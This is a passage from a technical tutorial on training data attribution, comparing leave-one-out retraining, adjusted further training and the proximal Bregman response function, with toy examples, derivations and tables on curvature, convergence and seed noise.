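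To measure the effect of non-convergence in real networks, Bae and colleagues trained each network further without an example, once with the ordinary loss and once with a modified loss (the PBRF) under which the stopped model counts as optimal. They then measured the average distance between the two versions' outputs on the training data. For the small transformer this distance was 61.7, slightly more than the 57.9 between cold and warm starts. For VGG13 on MNIST the two distances were 8.6 and 7.4. For AlexNet, another convolutional network, they were 0.12 and 13.4, so non-convergence mattered much less. The outputs of different models have different scales, so these distances are comparable only within a model.

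### How a removal builds up step by step

Subtracting the extra-training effect gives −0.05 in the example, while retraining for the original length gives −0.08. To see where the remaining difference comes from, we can follow two runs of gradient descent that start from the same parameters, one with $z_i$ and one without it. Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters after $k$ steps with the example, and $\theta_k^{-i}$ the parameters without it. The updates are

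$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla R(\theta_k),$$

$$\theta^{-i}_{k+1} = \theta^{-i}_k - \eta\nabla R(\theta^{-i}_k) + \frac{\eta}{n}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^{-i}_k).$$

Let $d_k = \theta^{-i}_k - \theta_k$ be the gap between the runs. While the gap is small, the difference between the two gradients of $R$ is approximately $H_k d_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian at $\theta_k$. The gradient of the removed example is also nearly the same in both runs. Subtracting one update from the other therefore gives

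$$d_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta H_k)\,d_k + \frac{\eta}{n}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k).$$

Each step adds a small change to the gap between the two runs, in the direction that raises the loss on the missing example. It also multiplies the existing gap by $I - \eta H_k$, which shrinks the gap in directions with positive curvature, as long as the learning rate is not too large. The overall gradient $\nabla R(\theta_k)$ cancels because both runs follow it.

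Hara and colleagues derived this recursion for minibatch training. The two runs start from the same parameters and use the same minibatches, except that one run skips $z_i$ whenever it comes up. The push occurs only at those steps, and its size is $\eta/B$ instead of $\eta/n$, where $B$ is the minibatch size. The average push per step is still about $\eta/n$, because a minibatch contains $z_i$ about $B/n$ of the time.

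The recursion is an approximation, and small errors can build up. Hara and colleagues bounded the error for a single epoch. If every example's loss is smooth and strongly convex, the bound shrinks with each step after the one that used the removed example. Without convexity, the bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even with a lower learning rate for longer runs. For deep networks, the recursion explains the mechanism but doesn't guarantee accurate numbers.

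Applying the recursion repeatedly from a gap of zero gives the total after $K$ steps:

$$d_K \approx \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} (I-\eta H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_s).$$

The gap starts at zero at the original initialisation in retraining, and the sum covers every step of the original run, whereas in adjusted further training the gap starts at zero at $\theta^f$ and the sum covers only the steps after it. The two sums share no steps, so they can be close only if the example's gradient and the curvature stay similar between the original run and the further training, or if the pushes from early steps have mostly faded by the end.

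### Curvature and training time

To see how quickly early pushes fade, take a single direction in which the curvature is a constant $c$ and the example's gradient has a constant component $b$. The sum is then a geometric series:

$$d_K = \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^K}{c} \approx \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-ct}}{c},$$

where $t = \eta K$ is the training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, obtain the same expression for minibatch training by treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant over part of the run.

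The fraction $(1-e^{-ct})/c$ is the response to a constant push. When $ct$ is large, the response levels off at $1/c$, the value in the influence function. When $ct$ is small, the response is approximately $t$, so it grows in proportion to training time. The table compares an original run of training time 100 with a continuation of training time 10.

| Curvature | Retraining, time 100 | Continuation, time 10 | Limit |
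|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63.2 | 9.5 | 100 |

In the steep direction, the continuation gives the same answer as retraining, although it is a tenth as long. In the flat direction, it produces only 15% of retraining's effect. If the curvature is slightly negative, which can happen before convergence, the response grows without limit. At a curvature of −0.01, it reaches about 172 after a time of 100.

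These differences can change the ranking of the examples as well as their scores. Suppose that removing example A gives a push of 20 in the steep direction only, removing example B gives a push of 1 in the flat direction only, and the output is equally sensitive to both directions. Ignoring the common factor of $1/n$, retraining gives an effect of 20 for A and 63.2 for B, so B matters more. The continuation gives 20 and 9.5, so A appears to matter more. Subtracting the extra-training effect does not change this ranking, because the figures are already differences between runs with and without the example.

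Unusual examples are especially likely to have gradients along flat directions of the loss. In a linear model with squared error, if an example's input is orthogonal to all the others, only that example contributes curvature along its input, and its weight in the training loss is just $1/n$. A short continuation can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of removing an example that no other example in the dataset could replace.

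Continuing training can approximate retraining if both the original run and the continuation are long enough for the response to level off in every direction that affects the output. It can also do so if the continuation has the same training time as the original run, and the example's gradient and the curvature are about the same in both periods. In either case, the two procedures must also lead toward minima that make the same predictions.

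In the example with 100 targets, the curvature is 1 everywhere. The response is 0.5 for the continuation, 0.8 for retraining and 1 at convergence. Multiplying these by −0.101 gives the three effects for the target of 20. A continuation as long as the original run would give −0.08, which matches retraining. But it would also move the full-data model from 8 to 9.6, so the experimenter would be studying a rather different model from the one they were given.

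In practice, further training is usually much shorter than the original run. Wei and colleagues used the same batch size in both stages, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a measure of relative training time. The table applies this measure to the networks they trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, using the learning rates they reported.

| Dataset | Original run (learning rate × epochs) | Further training (learning rate × epochs) | Ratio of training times |
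|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and Energy | 0.3 × 1,000 | 0.03 × 500 | 1/20 |
| FICO | 0.001 × 1,000 | 0.0001 × 200 | 1/50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 × 50 | 0.04 × 10 | 1/50 |
| Folktables | 0.01 × 100 | 0.0001 × 25 | 1/400 |

Concrete and Energy are small engineering datasets, FICO contains credit records, and Folktables contains census records for predicting income. If a direction is so flat that the response keeps growing throughout both stages, even the longest of these continuations would produce only about 5% of the effect of retraining. The results are still valid measurements of sensitivity, but they may be poor estimates of contribution.

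Short training has a similar effect to damping, which adds a positive constant $\delta$ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it. Damping changes the influence function's response in a direction of curvature $c$ from $1/c$ to $1/(c+\delta)$. Bae, Lin and colleagues show that setting $\delta = 1/t$ gives roughly the same behaviour as stopping after training time $t$. For the flat direction in the earlier table, this gives 9.1 for the continuation and 50 for retraining, compared with actual values of 9.5 and 63.2. So the stronger the damping, the shorter the continuation that the influence function resembles.

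### Subtracting the full-data run

The remedy for the extra-training effect is to train the finished model further twice, once without the example and once with it, and compare the results. In symbols, adjusted further training measures

$$g\big(z,\,A'(D_{-i},\theta^f)\big) - g\big(z,\,A'(D,\theta^f)\big).$$

The full-data run doesn't depend on which example is left out, so one full-data run can serve as the baseline for every removal. For 50 left-out examples, the adjustment takes 51 runs instead of 50. Wei and colleagues repeat the comparison with many random seeds and average the results, because the order of the examples also affects where each run ends.

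In the example with 100 targets, subtraction gives the changes the same signs as the effects of retraining. All three raw changes are positive, so every target appears to have been lowering $\theta$. The cosine similarity between the raw changes and the effects of retraining is only 0.04. After subtraction it is 1, because each adjusted effect is the same fraction of the corresponding retraining effect.

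The Pearson and Spearman correlations are 1 both before and after subtraction, since a constant shift changes neither. Subtracting the output of the full-data run therefore doesn't help a researcher who only wants to rank training examples by their effect on a single test example. But it is necessary for determining whether an example helps or harms the model, or by how much.

Subtraction doesn't always remove the shift completely. When Wei and colleagues used the full-data run as the baseline, the scores on Folktables and on SST-2, the film-review data for their BERT classifier, still contained a constant bias. It changed from epoch to epoch, which made the cosine similarities very noisy. On their other four datasets, this baseline gave much the same results as the one they used in their main experiments.

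One possible cause is how they left an example out. They subtracted $L(z_i;\theta)/n$ from the loss on every minibatch and did not rescale what remained. The total weight on the data falls from 1 to $1 - 1/n$, which slows training as if the learning rate were lower by a fraction $1/n$. This wouldn't matter at a stationary point, but if the model is still improving, the slower run falls behind the full-data run by an amount of order $1/n$, the same order as the effect of removing the example.

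The example with 100 targets shows the size of this bias. Under this weighting, the adjusted effects of removing 20, 10 and 0 are −0.057, −0.007 and +0.043, while averaging the loss over the remaining 99 targets gives −0.051, 0 and +0.051. All three have shifted down by about 0.007. Retraining has the same problem. With the subtracted loss, removing the target of 20 changes the result of retraining by −0.113 instead of −0.081. Averaging over the remaining examples replaces the push $\nabla L(z_i;\theta)/n$ in the recursion with

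$$\frac{\nabla L(z_i;\theta) - \nabla R(\theta)}{n-1}.$$

The two versions differ by approximately $\nabla R(\theta)/n$, which is zero only if the model has converged. Two experimenters who both think they have removed the same example from the same unconverged model can therefore get noticeably different results.

For their main results, Wei and colleagues removed the bias by replacing the full-data baseline with the average over all the leave-one-out runs. The scores for each test example then add up to zero. This removes any shift that all the removals share, whatever its cause, but it also makes the scores relative. Suppose the experimenter removes only the targets 20, 16 and 15, one at a time. Each removal lowers $\theta$, but subtracting the average effect makes the scores for 16 and 15 positive. The distortion should be smaller for a large random sample, in which the effects of helpful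 and harmful examples partly cancel out.

Subtracting the average also makes the cosine similarity less demanding. If the measured effects $a$ have a mean of zero and the predictions $b$ have a mean of $\bar b$, then

$$\cos(a,b) = r\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. The two measures are equal if the predictions also average zero. Otherwise the cosine is closer to zero than the correlation. A constant error in the measured effects can no longer lower the score, although a constant error in the predictions still can.

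### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtraction removes the effect of extra training on the model as a whole, but the removed example's own gradient also changes as training continues. In the example with 100 targets, the gradient of the loss on the target of 20 is −12 at the final parameters and −11 after further training on the full dataset. The change can be much larger in a classifier. Suppose the model gives an example's correct class a probability of 0.6 when training stops and 0.9 after the continuation. The size of the cross-entropy loss's slope with respect to that class's score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so late in the continuation, removing the example affects the parameters only a quarter as strongly per step as at the start.

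Wei and colleagues account for this in a general influence formula for models that have not converged. If the model is nearly stationary, the correction amounts to taking the example's gradient at the parameters after further training instead of at $\theta^f$. The resulting change differs between examples, unlike the shift that all removals share, so it can alter a Pearson correlation or a ranking, and no common baseline can remove it.

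The sensitivity of the output to $\theta$ also changes during further training. In the same example, suppose the experimenter measures the loss on a test target of 12 instead of $\theta$ itself. This loss is 8 at the final parameters and 4.5 after further training on all the data. Further training without the target of 20 gives about 4.65, so the adjusted effect is +0.15. But the slope of the test loss is −4 at the final parameters and only −3 after the full-data run, so the same change in $\theta$ would have affected the original model's loss more.

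Another option is to subtract the parameters before computing the test loss. The two continuations end at 8.95 and 9, a difference of −0.05. Adding this to the original value of 8 gives about 7.95, which raises the test loss by 0.20, compared with 0.33 when retraining for the original length. Subtracting parameters comes closer to retraining here, but it misses the part of the removal effect that had yet to build up when the short continuation ended.

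### Two-stage leave-one-out retraining

Bae and colleagues tested this version under the name "two-stage LOO retraining" (LOO stands for leave-one-out), though both stages are further training. They continued training from the final parameters twice, once with the full dataset and once without the example. They then added the difference between the two resulting sets of parameters to the final parameters and measured the loss on test examples there.

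They compared the results with influence estimates for fully connected networks with two hidden layers, on Concrete, Energy, a tenth of MNIST and a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They computed these estimates with the true Hessian rather than the Gauss-Newton approximation from their main experiments. The table compares the correlations for further training with and without the full-data run.

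| Dataset | Pearson, without full-data run | Pearson, two-stage | Spearman, without full-data run | Spearman, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The two-stage version did better on all four datasets by both measures. The improvement on Concrete would be weak evidence by itself, because Bae and colleagues removed 20 examples in each experiment, and a Pearson correlation of 0.52 from 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.78. The consistency across datasets and the size of the improvements on MNIST and FashionMNIST are more convincing.

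Subtracting a constant can't change the Pearson correlation, so something else must explain why it improved. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues subtracted parameters instead of outputs. The two-stage version measures the test loss close to the final parameters, where the influence function also takes its gradients. Ordinary further training measures it at a point that may be far away, where the test loss can respond quite differently to the same change in the parameters. If they pooled several test examples in one correlation, that would also help explain the improvement, because extra training shifts each test example's loss by a different amount.

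All these correlations are with influence estimates, so they don't measure how well the two-stage version predicts the result of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues compared the same kind of influence estimates with cold-start retraining on the four datasets and found Pearson correlations between −0.19 and −0.01. Their cold-start runs were longer than the original run and had no full-data baseline of the same length, so non-convergence may also explain part of that disagreement.

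## Random training order and initialisation: when noise hides the effect

Training the toy models so far involved no randomness, so repeating a run would have given exactly the same parameters. In a real network, changing only the random seed often changes the predictions by much more than removing one example does. If someone trains one model with the example and one without it, most of the difference between the two may be unrelated to the example.

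### Where the randomness comes from

Many training programs use dropout, data augmentation or both, in addition to random starting parameters and a random order of the examples. Data augmentation modifies the training images at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, flipping and shifting the images at random and blanking out patches of them.

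A fixed random seed determines all these choices, but two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor computes parts of a long sum in parallel, and with some settings it combines them in an order that varies between runs. The resulting differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of training steps.

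Randomness matters even when the loss has only one minimum. Suppose the 100 targets in the earlier example, whose mean is 10, have a standard deviation of 5. Each step now uses 10 targets drawn at random with replacement, instead of all 100, and the learning rate is 0.1. The parameter $\theta$ never settles at 10, because each step pulls it toward the mean of a different minibatch. After a long run, $\theta$ is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Removing the target of 20 lowers the average by 0.10, so chance typically moves the result three or four times as far as the removal.

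With 10,000 targets, the removal would lower the average by only 0.001, but the standard deviation would still be 0.36, because it depends on the minibatch size and learning rate, not the size of the dataset. In a network with many minima, different initialisations add further variation, which remains even after training converges.

### Expected removal effects

One response is to define the removal effect as an average over seeds. Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in a training run, including the initial parameters, and write $A(D,\xi)$ for the resulting model. The expected removal effect of example $z_i$ is

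$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(z, A(D_{-i},\xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(z, A(D,\xi))\big].$$

Further training also has an expected effect. Both of its averages start from the same final parameters $\theta^f$, and only the random choices in the continuation vary.

To estimate an expected effect, one can train $r$ models with the example and $r$ without it, all with different seeds, and subtract one average from the other. If the output has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, each average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$, and their difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$. Making this half the size of an effect $\delta$ requires

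$$r = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the loss on a test example varies by 0.01 between seeds, and removing one training example changes it by 0.0001 on average. The formula then gives 80,000 pairs, or 160,000 training runs. The same full-data runs can serve as the baseline for every removal, but each further example still takes another 80,000 runs. With this many runs, the true effect is only two standard errors, so an ordinary significance test at the 5% level detects it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs.

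The toy model above needs about 103 pairs. Fifty pairs, the number of seeds in the GPT2-small test described earlier, would be enough if the effect were at least $0.4\sigma$. The effect of one example shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the dataset size, so the required number of runs grows as $n^2$ if the noise stays the same.

Using more seeds gives a more precise estimate of each expected effect, but it doesn't make the effects of retraining and further training agree. In the earlier example with two training points, suppose the second parameter starts at a random value with a mean of zero. The average effect of retraining without the second point is then −2, but the effect of further training is still zero for every seed.

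### Sharing seeds between runs

The number of runs falls if the two models in each pair share a seed. They then start from the same parameters and see the same minibatches, so much of the luck is common to both and cancels in the difference. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/r}$, and the required number of pairs becomes

$$r = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

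With a correlation of 0.99, the 80,000 pairs in the example above fall to 800.

Using the same seed doesn't always make the runs match. If the experimenter deletes an example from the dataset before shuffling, the shuffle may put all the other examples into different minibatches. It is safer to leave the example in the order and give its loss a weight of zero, as Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) did in the leave-one-out experiments in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*.

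In the toy model with minibatches, using the same minibatches in both runs gives a correlation of about 0.98 and reduces the number of pairs of runs needed from 103 to two. The remaining noise depends on when the removed target comes up. The two runs differ only at steps that draw the target of 20, about one in ten. Leaving it out lowers $\theta$ by about 0.1 each time, and this difference then shrinks by 10% per step. If training stops just after such a step, the removal effect looks larger than if it had stopped ten steps later. A short further-training run on a real dataset has the same problem, because each example comes up only once per epoch.

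We can avoid this by subtracting $L(z_i;\theta)/n$ from the loss on every minibatch, whether or not it contains the example. In the toy model, this pushes $\theta$ by about −0.01 at every step instead of −0.1 at one step in ten. The gap between paired runs then stays very close to −0.10, so one pair is enough. This takes one extra gradient per step. As the previous section explained, it also slows training by a fraction $1/n$, which biases the result if the model has not converged. Multiplying the remaining loss by $n/(n-1)$ corrects for that.

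Pairing works so well here because the curvature is positive. In a deep network the curvature is negative in some directions, and a gap between the runs grows in those directions. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, analysed two runs that share their initial parameters, minibatches and all other random choices but minimise slightly different losses. If the difference between the two losses has size $\epsilon$, they prove that the distance between the parameters after training time $t$ is at most

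$$C\epsilon\, t\,\big(1 + e^{2At}\big),$$

where $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change and $C$ is another constant. The exponential makes this a pessimistic bound, and actual runs may stay much closer together. But Schioppa and colleagues found that the first-order effect of a small change in the loss grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. They also found that influence functions became less accurate over time in BERT and ResNet models, even with deterministic training.

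The most negative curvature in the ResNet experiments was about −5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gap between two runs in such a direction would grow by roughly 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. The direction of negative curvature changes during training, so no gap would keep growing at this rate, but two runs can separate even if the growth isn't sustained. In the same way, rounding errors can separate runs that use identical data.

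As paired runs drift apart, their correlation falls and the benefit of pairing shrinks. At a correlation of 0.5, the example that needed 80,000 pairs would still need 40,000. An experimenter should therefore estimate the correlation from a few trial pairs rather than assume it is 0.99. Further training has an advantage because both runs start from the same trained parameters and usually last only a few epochs, which leaves them less time to separate.

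### How large the noise is in experiments

Nguyen and colleagues measured the noise for every pair of training and test examples in two small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times on the full training set and ten times with each example left out. They kept the last five checkpoints of every run, which gave 50 models with a given example and 50 without it. In one version of the experiment the initialisation varied between the ten runs, and in the other only the batch order varied.

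For each combination, they then tested whether the average removal effect differed from zero. They applied the same test to the influence function and to Grad-Dot, the inner product of the loss gradients for the training example and the test example. A high p-value means that noise could easily explain the effect. The table gives the average p-values.

| Dataset | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Grad-Dot |
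|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 |
| Three digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 |

On the digits, most of the noise came from the initialisation, and holding it fixed made the effects of most examples clear. On CIFAR-10, batch order alone hid most of the effects. This is surprising because the training set had only 500 images, compared with 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10, so removing one should have had an unusually large effect.

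The contrast between initialisation and batch order is more reliable than any single p-value. A well-calibrated test gives an average p-value of 0.5 when there is no effect, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the calibration is off. The test treats all 2,500 pairings of a model with the example and a model without it as separate observations, although there are only 50 models of each kind, which makes the p-values too low. It also measures variation across models with different starting points, even though shared starting points can cancel some of that variation in the average, and this makes the p-values too high.

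Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an attribution is trustworthy only if the removal effect is large compared with its standard deviation across runs. Such cases were rare but appeared in all their experiments. They also argue that effects dominated by noise are useless for evaluating attribution methods, because the methods have no stable value to predict.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, are more optimistic about what averaging can recover. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on the Concrete data for 580 steps with minibatches of 32. They retrained it leaving out one example at a time and compared its output on one test input with predictions from unrolled differentiation. This method traces an example's effect through every step of the original run, much like the recursion in the previous section.

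The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs. For averages over many seeds, it rose steadily with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 once there were hundreds. The prediction method was the same in both comparisons. The full-data models and the retrained models used independently chosen seeds, so pairing the seeds wasn't necessary to find the signal, although it might have reduced the number of runs needed.

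In earlier studies, researchers took low correlations with leave-one-out retraining as evidence that influence functions fail in deep networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid, and that they would expect even a good method to show a low correlation over a few runs. Their experiment supports that, but it used a single test input and a small network trained on about 1,000 examples. It also doesn't show that the methods in the earlier studies would have done well with more seeds, because a near-zero correlation from single runs could come from either an accurate method or a useless one.

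### Separating training noise from errors in the scores

How much noise lowers a correlation depends on its size relative to the signal. Suppose an experimenter retrains a model on many different subsets of the data. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the expected output across subsets, which is the signal, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between runs on the same subset. With $R$ runs per subset, the noise in each average has a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This noise is independent of the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged but increases the variance of the outputs. The measured Pearson correlation is therefore

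$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with the noise-free outputs. Vary and colleagues point out that Charles Spearman described this weakening, known as attenuation, in 1904. It applies equally if the subsets are leave-one-out datasets.

The formula fits the result on the Concrete data. Suppose a predictor reached a correlation of 0.9 with 300 runs per example, and only noise in the retrained models kept it below 1. Then $\lambda$ would be about 70, and the same predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.12 with one run per example.

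Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three models, using 300 or 400 random halves of the training data and 20 or 40 runs on each half. The table gives their estimates and the highest Pearson correlation that a perfect method could reach.

| Model and data | Noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ | Highest correlation, 1 run per subset | Highest correlation, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
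| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

QNLI is a set of question-and-sentence pairs, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text. ResNet-9 may have been much noisier than the two language models partly because it started from random parameters, while they started from fixed pretrained ones. Further training also starts from fixed parameters.

These ratios are for groups of examples, but they also give a rough estimate for single examples if we assume that individual effects are additive and have a typical size $\tau$. Each example has an even chance of being in a random half of the data, so it contributes $\tau^2/4$ to the variance of the output. The signal variance for $n$ examples is therefore $n\tau^2/4$. The noise variance is $\lambda$ times this, or $\lambda n/4$ times the square of a typical single effect.

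For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, the standard deviation of the noise is about 200 times a typical effect, so detecting a typical image's effect would take over 300,000 independent pairs of runs. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which has only 4,656 chunks of training text, the noise is about 21 times a typical effect, and about 3,600 pairs would be enough. Examples with unusually large effects would need far fewer. This explains why retraining on random subsets can give useful results with a few runs per subset, even where leave-one-out retraining on the same model is hopeless.

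Averaging more runs per subset reduces the noise, but for a fixed number of retrainings it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues train on each subset at least twice, estimate the noise variance from the differences between repeated runs, and subtract its contribution from the variance of the averages. The corrected correlation estimates the value that infinitely many runs per subset would give. On CIFAR-10, two runs per subset with the correction gave a less biased estimate than 20 runs without it. The method also reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

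The correction is much harder to apply to single examples. With a noise variance tens of thousands of times the signal variance, the estimated signal would be a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers.

The attribution scores are noisy too, because a different seed would give a different model and different scores. Vary and colleagues treat this as a second source of attenuation, with its own noise-to-signal ratio $c$. Averaging the scores from $E$ models replaces $\lambda/R$ in the formula with $c/E$. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, the scores from two models were usually enough to predict the LDS of a large ensemble to within 0.008, although the noisiest method needed five.

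A low measured correlation can therefore come from noise in the retrained models, noise in the scores, or a method that gets even the average effects wrong. Noise in the scores can be substantial. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, averaging influence scores over several models often raised the LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6.

Someone who has only one finished model can't average over others, and may not want to, because some of the apparent noise may be a real property of that model. Two networks trained with different seeds can differ in how sensitive they are to a particular example. Averaging removes this difference, which helps when predicting the average result of retraining but not when predicting what further training would do to one of the networks.

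### Is seed variation a nuisance?

Wei and colleagues describe the random choices in training as a "nuisance parameter" and would ideally average over them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue instead that randomness is central to attribution. In their view, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and attribution should predict how the whole distribution, not just its average, changes when an example is missing.

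They illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from seed to seed. An expected removal effect would largely miss this neighbour, though it would matter to a developer who wants training to give reproducible results.

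Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random subsets of the Concrete data, each missing a tenth of the examples, by how much the missing data changed the mean output and, separately, the variance. The two rankings shared only 8% of their top tenth, when chance would give 10%. On MNIST they shared 11%. However, with 50 runs per subset, each variance estimate is typically off by around 20%, so noise in the variance ranking could account for some of the disagreement.

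The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different random choices. Wei and colleagues average over the order of the examples in further training, which they run only to take the measurement. Nobody will use the resulting model, so it makes sense to remove the effect of that order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study the variation between models that someone might have trained and used.

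Neither average directly answers what someone with one particular model may want to know, which is how that model would have turned out without the example. Nguyen and colleagues mention the possibility of holding the user's model fixed and treating only the retrained model as random. The expected difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(z, A(D_{-i},\xi))\big] - g(z,\theta^f) = \delta_i + \Big(\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[g(z, A(D,\xi))\big] - g(z,\theta^f)\Big).$$

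The term in brackets is the gap between the user's model and the average model trained on the full data. It is the same for every removed example, so it doesn't change their ranking. But with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a removal effect of 0.0001, the gap would typically be about 100 times the effect, and almost all of the measured difference would come from chance in the original run.

Repeating the original run with the same seed but without the example would remove that term at the start. But if the paired runs drift apart, the result depends on details unrelated to the example's content, such as whether its minibatch stays one example short or gets a replacement. Two equally reasonable versions of the same experiment could then give effects with opposite signs. Both runs in adjusted further training start from the user's model, so the method avoids the gap between that model and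 the average model, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

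## Redefining the question so that a stopped model counts as optimal

Adjusted further training needs a full-data run for comparison, because a stopped model usually keeps improving when training resumes. Bae and colleagues avoid that run by replacing the training loss with a similar objective that the stopped model already minimises. Training on this objective changes the model only if an example is removed, so any change is due to the removal. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise the new objective for each amount of weight taken from the example. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions in neural networks approximate the PBRF, not the result of retraining.

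### Building the objective

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for an input $x$, and let $\ell(u,y)$ be the loss when the output is $u$ and the right answer is $y$. The loss on example $z_j$ is then $L(z_j;\theta) = \ell(f(x_j;\theta), y_j)$. When example $z_i$ loses weight $\epsilon$, the PBRF is

$$\theta^{\mathrm{PB}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta),\, f(x_j;\theta^f)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta^f\|^2 .$$

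Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing the example.

The first term holds the predictions on the training data close to those of the stopped model. It measures the difference with a Bregman divergence,

$$D_j(u,v) = \ell(u,y_j) - \ell(v,y_j) - \nabla \ell(v,y_j)^\top (u-v),$$

where the gradient is with respect to the output. This is the height of the loss at the new output $u$ above the tangent drawn at the old output $v$. The second term subtracts the loss on the removed example, so it favours parameters that do worse on that example. The third penalises distance from the final parameters, and its strength $\delta$ is the damping constant from the influence function.

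Before any removal, $\epsilon$ is zero and only the divergence and the distance penalty remain. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the predictions stay the same. The objective is therefore zero at the final parameters $\theta^f$ and, because of the distance penalty, positive everywhere else. This makes $\theta^f$ its only minimum, however steep the training loss is there. The argument requires a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but not convexity in the parameters, which deep networks lack.

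For squared error, the divergence takes a simple form:

$$D_j(u,v) = \tfrac12(u-y_j)^2 - \tfrac12(v-y_j)^2 - (v-y_j)(u-v) = \tfrac12(u-v)^2 .$$

The right answer $y_j$ cancels out, leaving squared-error training with the stopped model's own predictions as targets, which the model fits perfectly from the start. The same happens with cross-entropy. Suppose the stopped model gives an image of a seven a probability of 0.6 for "7", 0.3 for "1" and 0.1 for "9". The training loss would push the first probability towards 1, but the divergence is smallest when all three stay as they are.

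The removed example also appears in the first term, which limits how far its own prediction moves. At $\epsilon = 1/n$, the curved parts of its divergence and its negated loss cancel, leaving a constant push on the prediction in the direction that raises the loss. This push is zero if the model fits the example perfectly. In the earlier problem with two training points, removing the second point therefore has no effect under the PBRF or further training, but retraining from zero changes the prediction by −2.

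### The stopped toy model

The model with 100 targets shows how the PBRF compares with the earlier measurements. Training stopped at $\theta = 8$, so every prediction is 8 and the first term is $\frac12(\theta-8)^2$. If the damping is negligible, removing the target of 20 requires

$$(\theta - 8) - \tfrac{1}{100}(\theta - 20) = 0,$$

which gives $\theta \approx 7.879$, a change of −0.121. The next table adds the other two removals.

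| Removed target | PBRF | Influence function at 8 | Adjusted further training | Retraining, same length | Retraining, both runs converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.121 | −0.120 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +0.081 | +0.080 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

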